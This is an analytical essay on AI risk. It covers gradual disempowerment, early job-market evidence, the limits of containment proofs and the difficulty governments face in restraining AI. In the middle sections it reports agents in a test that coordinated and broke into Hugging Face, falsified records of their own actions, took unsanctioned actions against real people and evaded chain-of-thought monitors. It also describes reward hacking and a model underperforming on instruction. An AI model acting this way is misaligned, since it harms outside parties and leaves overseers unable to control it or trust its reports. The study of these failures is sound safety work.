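The main criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough. It points out that if people stop earning wages, the income goes to the owners of the machines, who are also people. Even if AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The owners would still be the main customers for culture, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose their position. The author finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the laboratories would all be disempowered unless the AI was misaligned. The author thinks a small group of people is more likely to end up with nearly all the power, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused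 by misalignment.

One reply is that people can own something without directing it. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but the King does not decide how much it collects or how the money is used. Shareholders who could not follow what their AI-run companies were doing might be in a similar position. But the example also supports the critics, because English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I lost his in a civil war and was executed. How well truthful advisers protect people also depends on whom the advisers serve. A ministry's AI might faithfully serve the ministry's interests even when the minister or the public wanted something else.

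*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that people will have time to respond, because the process is slow and they could use AI to understand it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off major conflict before it arrives.

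If he is right, the timing would help, because strikes work only while employers still need the strikers. American voters have already begun to push back. The podcast host Rob Wiblin judges that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash in the 2026 congressional elections, in which the Democrats made large gains. Elections do not guarantee that policy will change, but they give voters a way to correct it, which the scenario leaves out.

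For someone who lives on wages, it makes little difference whether power passes to AI systems or to a few dozen owners. The criticism seriously weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it has much less effect on the claim that most people would. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that the best-paid workers in the UK already get the smallest share of their income from wages and own the most wealth, so they are the best placed to gain if AI raises the returns on capital. Large enough job losses could therefore be one way most people lose control, and ranking the two as separate dangers understates the importance of jobs.

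### What has happened to jobs so far

Nothing on the scale that gradual disempowerment requires has happened yet. The most detailed American evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%, so growth there may have slowed a little, but there was no general loss of jobs. The paper cites three earlier analyses that also found no widespread decline in exposed work.

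Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both had started at 100, they would now stand at 89 and 110, putting the most exposed groups 19% below the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Most of the difference comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and pay has barely adjusted. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

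Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. When the first version of the study came out in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. It also remains when they exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The sample also leans towards large firms and includes only firms that survived the whole period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and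 the UK.

The records end in June 2026, before the release of the strongest current models, and employers usually take time to reorganise around a new tool. The records are good evidence that mass replacement had not begun by that summer, but a poor basis for predicting what will happen in 2028.

A small fall in junior hiring could still matter for control. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms which replace beginners with AI save money now but reduce the supply of experts later. Software written by AI still needs people who can check and repair it, and those people usually learned by doing junior work. If firms hire too few juniors for ten years, fewer people will be able to tell whether an AI system's work is sound, at a time when much more depends on it. This is mostly a forecast so far, since nobody has yet measured a shortage of senior staff caused by AI. The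 shortage could arise if each firm simply left training to the others, even with a healthy democracy and no hostile AI.

### Distraction and public opinion

Some critics object to the ranking because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is doing now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. The researchers presented AI's risks in different ways and then measured what people worried about. Concern about present problems stayed high even among people who had just read dramatic warnings, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not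 automatically make people less alert to present ones.

This is good evidence against the claim that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about the other. But the two risks may still compete for parliamentary time, research money and newspaper space, which are more limited than concern. A minister with one AI bill to pass may have to choose between rules on hiring software and rules on training runs, even if the public is very worried about both.

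Wiblin cites late-2026 figures in which 67% of Americans say that AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development, as do almost 80% of Republicans. These figures don't show whether people want more caution because they are worried about their jobs, their children or their survival.

Evidence on the reasons is older and points towards everyday harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises more when messages are about lost work, damaged relationships or mental health. The study tested messages on 1,063 people, but it was published in November 2025, well before agents broke into Hugging Face and Coxon resigned. Wiblin thinks those two events did more than anything else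 to build support in Congress for action on AI, though he favours strong rules and offers no measurement of this. Still, legislators may well be responding to loss of control while many of their voters are thinking about work.

Both groups can support a slowdown, though they may want different things from it. A tax on AI use and a promise to protect entry-level jobs might satisfy a voter who fears unemployment, but they would do almost nothing to stop a laboratory from training a system it could not control.

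## Whether people can stay in control of systems smarter than they are

No theorem rules out controlling a system smarter than its makers, although people sometimes cite one as if it did. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses a result Turing proved in 1936 to prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people.

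### What the mathematics rules out

Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts, stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever" and running for ever if it is "stops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist.

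Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to show that no program can perfectly check whether other programs will do harm. For any program T and any input, they construct a new program that first runs T on that input, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part. A perfect harm checker would therefore reveal whether T stops, which no program can determine for every T and input.

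The proof concerns procedures that must work for all programs. A theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever print the letter A, yet it is easy to write a program that never does. Engineers do not have to judge every possible program, because they can choose one they know how to prove safe. They can also use a checker that rejects any program it cannot prove harmless. It would never pass a harmful program, but it would reject many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if people can block it when it would do harm and let it run otherwise. If people do not have to let every harmless system run, containment is possible, but it is uncertain how much useful work would get past the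 checker.

A problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases, as Alfonseca and colleagues' own comparison with "busy beavers" shows. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size on a very simple machine. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians still did not know whether about 40 machines with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online group of professionals and amateurs settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, and confirmed that a machine discovered in 1989 was the busy beaver for that size. But confirming it took 35 years, and these programs are very small and have no contact with the outside world.

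Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about particular programs through formal verification, which has worked for train scheduling. They doubt that it could help with a superintelligence, which would have to take in the state of the world to be useful against epidemics or poverty. This practical worry is reasonable, but it is separate from their theorem. Proving that a system will never harm anyone would require a mathematical definition of harm and a reliable model of how the world responds to the system's actions, and nobody has either.

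David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, worked on formal verification through the Safeguarded AI programme. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) reports that he has since moved to a different approach, though he still considers proofs essential. One reason he gives is that he no longer thinks the world will coordinate on using AI safely.

### How training can teach cheating

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, so developers rely on training and testing. Training strengthens whatever the grader approves of, so a model can learn to earn high scores in ways its developers did not intend, which they call reward hacking. One agent, for example, put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomato plants.

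The incentive to cheat grows as tasks get harder, because honest work succeeds less often. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a model can solve a task honestly 5% of the time, so honest work earns 0.05 points on average. A crude cheat that always fools the grader earns a full point. The developer then adds a check that catches the crude cheat 90% of the time and deducts a point each time. The cheat now earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and training steers the model away from it. But a subtler cheat that the check catches only 20% of the time earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, twelve times as much as honest work. If the model finds that cheat, training will reinforce it. For honest work to earn more than cheating, the check has to catch every available cheat more than 47.5% of the time, including cheats the developer has not thought of.

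Something like this happened in an OpenAI experiment in 2025. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what developers call a chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its plans in the chain of thought. Developers therefore have good reason to read the chain of thought without using it to reward or penalise the model.

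Another remedy is to increase the reward for honesty. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training that rewards models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. In the example above, a model that earned 0.7 points for correctly reporting an impossible task would score higher than one that cheated subtly. But the grader would have to distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones, or the model would learn to give up on the difficult ones.

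### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a similar incentive led to a real attack. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. It had left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure what the models could do. The set included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

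METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

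METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the codes, although early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), described them as looking for the answers to their test. They were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they assumed in their reasoning that it would reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

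The agents had real but weak scruples. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused over whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted the word "GO". A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. This counts against Thorstad's suggestion that models might have absorbed enough human morality to hold back, because the morality they had absorbed gave way under mild pressure from their peers.

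At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. They managed it in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though the cases METR found were only small tests. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is less sinister, but an agent that can fool a scorer by altering records has learned a method that would also work on people who rely on those records.

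OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Complex cheating had become more common during the run, and the training had reinforced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signals. In late May, one team had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how important this was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two the next day.

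Better use of existing safeguards might have prevented the attack. OpenAI had software that reads agents' reasoning and raises an alarm, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Both findings come from OpenAI, which already knew what to look for.

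METR's inquiry was independent but narrow. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they could not question the main model. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. Their brief also excluded the questions that matter most for a future system: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to Christiano and Wiblin, the hack went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The inquiry supports the claim that the agents lacked these two traits, but it cannot show how easily a later model would acquire them.

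### The British tests

Other agents also went too far that month, during a cybersecurity challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

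AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that this made the outcome "entirely unsurprising". Some runs also contained an error that made the challenge look unsolvable by legitimate means. But in others the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and misbehaved anyway, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI had assumed that a model with alignment training would leave strangers alone without being explicitly told to.

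AISI later tested that assumption on GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, using a simulated internet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Clear instructions helped a great deal, but a rate of 0.4% among 1,200 agents, the number on the message board in July, would still mean about five attackers. In July, a single agent's message board was enough to draw in hundreds of others. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected the model's behavior.

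### Reading a model's reasoning is getting harder

The alarm that OpenAI says would have caught the July attack depends partly on agents writing down what they are doing. According to Astra's system card, its chain of thought reveals substantially less about what it is doing than those of earlier models. When told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less, and occasionally escaped notice as a result. It could also underperform on a test without getting caught when instructed to do so.

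Astra can also do much more without writing out any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. It also has far more control over what its chain of thought contains. On OpenAI's measure of this control, Astra scored 60.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1%, according to the news site Forkast. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could, in principle, leave out anything incriminating.

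OpenAI has not established the cause of the greater control. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design carries out part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, which alarmed safety researchers. Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues at OpenAI thought the alarm was unwarranted and said they had limited how far the design went. The system card attributes the greater control to something other than the design, and notes that it increased during training by reward and correlates with the ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly train the model on its chain of thought. If that is right, developers can lose the chain of thought as a source of information even when they avoid the mistake that Baker and colleagues identified.

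Most of the worrying results come from tests that told Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and monitors can still watch what a model does. They can see an agent delete a company's files, for example. But an agent's actions reveal much less if it deliberately does a poor job of safety research, because that looks like an honest mistake. If later models decline as much as Astra did, OpenAI expects that it will soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo points out.

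### Evidence that alignment is improving

Astra is also better behaved than its predecessor on most of the tests that OpenAI has published.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 | 34 |
| Went beyond the authorised target on very hard or impossible tasks | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research project | Apollo Research | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

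The coding tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, which makes them fairly realistic. But the flags come from a monitor, and Astra is harder to monitor. Missed misbehaviour could explain the whole drop from 73 to 34 if the monitor was less than half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's (34 ÷ 73 is about 47%). That seems unlikely for this category, which includes deleting data and disabling monitoring, because both leave traces in a model's actions. So the improvement is probably real for visible misbehaviour, but much less certain for hidden misbehaviour.

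After the July incident, OpenAI built the test that gave the 48% and 0% results, so a good score shows that OpenAI has dealt with a failure it knew about, at least under similar conditions. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that in 41% of its samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions are not substantial evidence either way.

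AI systems may also be able to do some alignment research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures chosen for the purpose. This is encouraging because there are many such failures and few human researchers. But the result does not show that the systems can find failures nobody has noticed, and someone still has to judge whether a fix has removed a problem or only hidden it.

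Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, could help with that because it does not depend on what the model writes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded using interpretability, the training data and the model's behaviour, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This supports part of Belrose and Pope's argument that access to a model's insides gives developers an advantage. But the model had one hidden objective and was much weaker than today's models, and the teams knew they were looking for a problem. OpenAI is now investigating whether readings of a model's internal activity could replace some of the information it is losing from the chain of thought.

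Low risk ratings are weaker evidence of alignment than they may appear. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but a model can be rated low-risk because it is not yet able to do great harm. A rating given for that reason would no longer hold once the models became capable enough, though one based on the models having good aims might still hold.

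Researchers are also studying whether weaker overseers can reliably judge stronger systems, which would matter more as people lose the ability to check those systems' work themselves.

Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds. He thinks fixing faulty rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. After that, as Patel summarises his view, the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while rapidly improving themselves. Christiano's doubts are one expert's judgement, but they fit the evidence from 2026, in which most of the successes involved failures that people had already identified.

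Several methods together could do better than any one of them. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But their failures would probably be linked. A model that could tell when it was being tested might, for that one reason, pass a behavioural test, give a misleading chain of thought and deceive the AI system assigned to study it.

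### Whether alignment would be enough

The limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 assume that people could lose control of a superintelligence even if one of these methods gave it the aims its developers intended. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. Two months earlier, the Astra system card had called a model's underlying alignment the main protection against harm from misbehaviour in a large-scale release, and said there was no substitute for it. The two positions can be consistent, because the system card was about a current model, whose work people can still often check.

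Ministers who relied on a well-aligned superintelligence to manage the electricity supply would be in the same position as the board with its brilliant adviser. If it recommended rebuilding the grid in an order that no engineer could understand, they could refuse, but they probably would not after twenty good recommendations.

The natural reply is that people already rely on many things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they could see that patients felt better. If a system has a long record of good results, perhaps people can trust it without understanding it.

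A good track record can justify trusting a system with some kinds of work. A computer can check a proof that no person could have found, and anyone can see whether a repaired engine runs. But it may take decades to learn whether an economic policy was a good one, and even then nobody can see how the alternatives would have turned out. Aspirin also acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but an AI system might act differently if it suspects it is being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in about half of Apollo's samples at the higher setting. A track record also belongs to a particular model, and companies now replace their models every few months, so the model in use may not be the one that earned the trust.

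Patients can also stop taking aspirin if it makes them ill. But a hospital that had replaced its doctors with an AI system that made better diagnoses could not easily stop using it, even if the diagnoses got worse.

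## How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

A country that relied on AI as heavily as that hospital could not easily switch it off. It could still forbid companies to train stronger AI, but it could enforce the ban only while it could find their chips and tell how they were being used. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) sets out how governments could lose that power. He works at MIRI, which expects superintelligence to lead to human extinction, but his question also matters to people who see no need for restraint now and might later change their minds.

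He judges each development by its effect on one plan. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move AI chips into data centres they can monitor, restrict research that would undermine the ban, and let rivals check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models. Slowing AI down would require most of the same measures as halting it, because a government cannot limit the pace of training it cannot see. A government that only held companies liable for harm would need far fewer of these measures.

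The plan aims to prevent what Barnett calls catastrophically dangerous models. These include models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A model that was good at AI research would therefore count even if it were otherwise harmless. Barnett describes 15 ways restraint could become harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

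| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cheating on chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | |
| Training limits | | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI and longer reasoning |
| Dangerous models | | | Training one; releasing its weights; releasing one that can run by itself |
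| Politics | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

Although the ratings are one researcher's judgement and come without probabilities, their pattern makes sense. A government can repair a faulty monitoring device or reverse a decision on inspections, but it cannot make people forget a better training method or ever be sure it has collected every copy of a file.

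### Chips that governments cannot find

Most AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centres, so governments could find most of it today. Barnett worries about the absolute number of chips elsewhere. Even if governments monitored 99% of the world's chips, the other 1% might be enough for a dangerous training run. He estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. He also cites a March 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At $40,000 each, that would be about 62,000 chips, enough to train a leading model if somebody assembled them in one place.

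Governments could also lose track of chips without any smuggling, as companies sell growing numbers of them to small buyers and small countries. Armed forces may refuse to let inspectors into their data centres, so even a state that had declared all its chips might fail to convince its rivals. A state that expected a ban might stockpile chips before it began, so discussing limits on AI could make them harder to impose.

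Hidden chips wear out, but the compute needed to train a given model also falls. If it fell by a factor of three each year, it would be 1/243 of its original level after five years. Even if nine-tenths of a hidden stockpile failed in that time, the remaining chips could be much closer to enough for training a dangerous model than the full stockpile was at the start.

New chips are easier to track because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Barnett thinks a simpler manufacturing method is unlikely to emerge soon, because new methods have taken decades to mature. If governments started tracking chips as they left the factory, the stock of hidden chips would at least stop growing.

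### How a limit on training wears out

A limit on training compute works only while dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the law forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, it will be 10²⁶/*a*ᵗ after *t* years. The limit fails when *a*ᵗ reaches 100, which happens after ln(100)/ln(*a*) years.

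| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the 10²⁴ limit fails | Extra years from a limit ten times lower | Years until 10²¹ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

A single graphics card that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second would take just under four months to perform 10²¹. Barnett thinks controlling AI through its chips would probably become infeasible once a single consumer card could train a dangerous model. Until then, governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would subject smaller clusters and more harmless work to inspection.

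The 3× figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8× reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. The study covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

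The 60× figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models released between 2023 and 2025. The paper uses scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which also reflect improvements in later stages of training. For each of several scores, it plots the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that score, then fits a line to measure how fast the compute needed fell. A weighted average of these rates is 57× a year, and the median is 16×. In one comparison, a model from the Chinese Qwen family used about a tenth of the training compute of a model released seven and a half months earlier and outperformed it, a rate of about 40× a year.

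The higher figure covers more of the training process, and it also measures how fast developers catch up with abilities others have already reached. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on a strong model's answers, a method called distillation, and they already know that the result is possible. Training efficiency may also have improved less than it appears, because newer models may have been trained for the benchmarks, and many reason for longer before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to inference.

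The method is also fragile. It gave a rate of about 2× a year at one score and about 30,000× at another, and a few unusual models can determine the trend. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable but still forecast that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold over the next year. The author's best guess is 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

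Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, has since estimated about 10× for all stages of training together, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. He admits in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his answer might change from one day to the next. With his range, the limit in the example would last between 1.2 and 6.6 years.

The 60× figure is probably too high if the limit begins before anyone has trained the dangerous model, because there would be no such model to distil. The figure fits better if the limit begins after such a model exists, or if someone breaks the rules and trains one.

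A limit on training compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage in those experiments grew from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶, and extending the trend to 10²³ gives more than 20,000×. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs, and a limit would stop the runs from growing. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000× figure is a long extrapolation, and Ho thinks that better training data also explains a good deal of the progress.

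Automated research could make AI harder for governments to restrain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if recursive self-improvement could accelerate through software alone, a shortage of chips would no longer hold AI back, and safeguards could quickly become inadequate. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. Few people can currently advance the leading models, so governments could track and interview them, but that would achieve little if AI systems did the research.

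Developers could also get around a limit by spreading a large training run over many clusters, each too small to need monitoring. Barnett cites Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained together over the internet. It is less than half the size of GPT-3, so no one has yet shown that the method works for a leading model. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, which would again make the rules more intrusive.

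### Why training is easier to prevent than use

If someone trains a dangerous model despite the limit, governments have to control who runs it, which is much harder. Training on 100,000 chips takes a very large data centre, whose power supply is hard to hide. Running the model takes only a few chips. If eight were enough, the chips that trained it could be divided into 12,500 clusters, each running its own copy. Each cluster could fit in a cupboard, so inspectors would have far more trouble finding them than finding a few large data centres.

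Even if a developer deleted the model, it could not prove that no copies remained. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, international inspectors could check for missing uranium by comparing its stock with its plants' production records. Copying a file removes nothing from the original, so a similar check would not reveal a hidden copy. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Even if secure equipment kept a perfect log, someone might extract the weights by measuring the physical behaviour of the chips. The developer, who has the best access to the machines, might also hide a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

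Other states would therefore have reason to act as though the model still existed. Barnett recommends monitoring the developer's computers and watching for attempts to remove the weights, but someone might have copied them before the monitoring began. Publishing the weights would be worse, since thousands of people could download them within hours. A dangerous model that could also copy itself to new servers and pay for its own computing would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme responses, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, but notes that some data centres are shielded against them.

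In the paper, which MIRI posted in June 2026, Barnett assumed that existing models were not catastrophically dangerous and that people could safely go on using them. His broad definition now makes that less certain. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing, quoted in Zvi's *AI #193*, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, while Rodriguez reports that it already does. METR judges that the models still cannot do the most important work alone, so whether they help substantially enough to meet Barnett's definition is a matter of degree, and he gives no test for deciding.

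### Theft of weights and research secrets

A government or laboratory can hold back a model only if nobody steals it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect model weights. The study reports at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and needs only enough chips to run the model.

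RAND describes five security levels according to the attackers each could withstand. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops cybercrime gangs or disloyal employees, and level 5 should withstand a state that has made the laboratory a priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 or getting to level 3. The talk is undated, and outsiders cannot check the guess because laboratories do not publish their levels.

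Research secrets are harder to protect than weights, because an engineer can carry one out in their head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to obtain them and notes that a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. In October 2026, OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug, according to a brief item in Zvi's *AI #190*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the problem manageable at the lower security levels, where ordinary good practice provides much of the protection. Withstanding the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, and some of these measures could take years to prepare. Researchers used to sharing ideas freely might leave for a rival without such restrictions.

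Christiano argues for slowing down now because laboratories cannot yet protect their models from theft. If a laboratory stops work on its newest model because it is going wrong, and China steals the model and carries on, the laboratory will be under great pressure to resume, whatever it has found. Its rival will have the same system and perhaps less concern for safety. As Patel summarises Christiano's view, laboratories should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can secure their weights and secrets. If they wait until a model is out of control, it may be too late to make stopping safe.

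This argument is strongest if a thief could do much with a stolen model. Rodriguez reports in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the US has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A Chinese laboratory could start using a stolen model at once, but it could run far fewer copies to do research, so the Americans might keep part of their lead. The advantage in chips would help much less if a few copies were enough to cause a catastrophe, or if software could improve quickly without many chips. Zvi thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up by their own efforts during a pause, but he agrees with Christiano about theft. Better security would also help companies that don't intend to slow down, so it is easier to agree on than a pause.

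### When restraint becomes politically impossible

Governments also need enough political support to use their powers. Barnett expects this support to be harder to win as people come to depend on AI at work, in medicine and for companionship. Investors who paid for data centres expecting models to keep improving would also lose money if the models stopped improving. AI companies can lobby against restrictions and might use their own models to persuade the public. Barnett cites one company that apparently funded an AI-written news site that attacked the company's critics.

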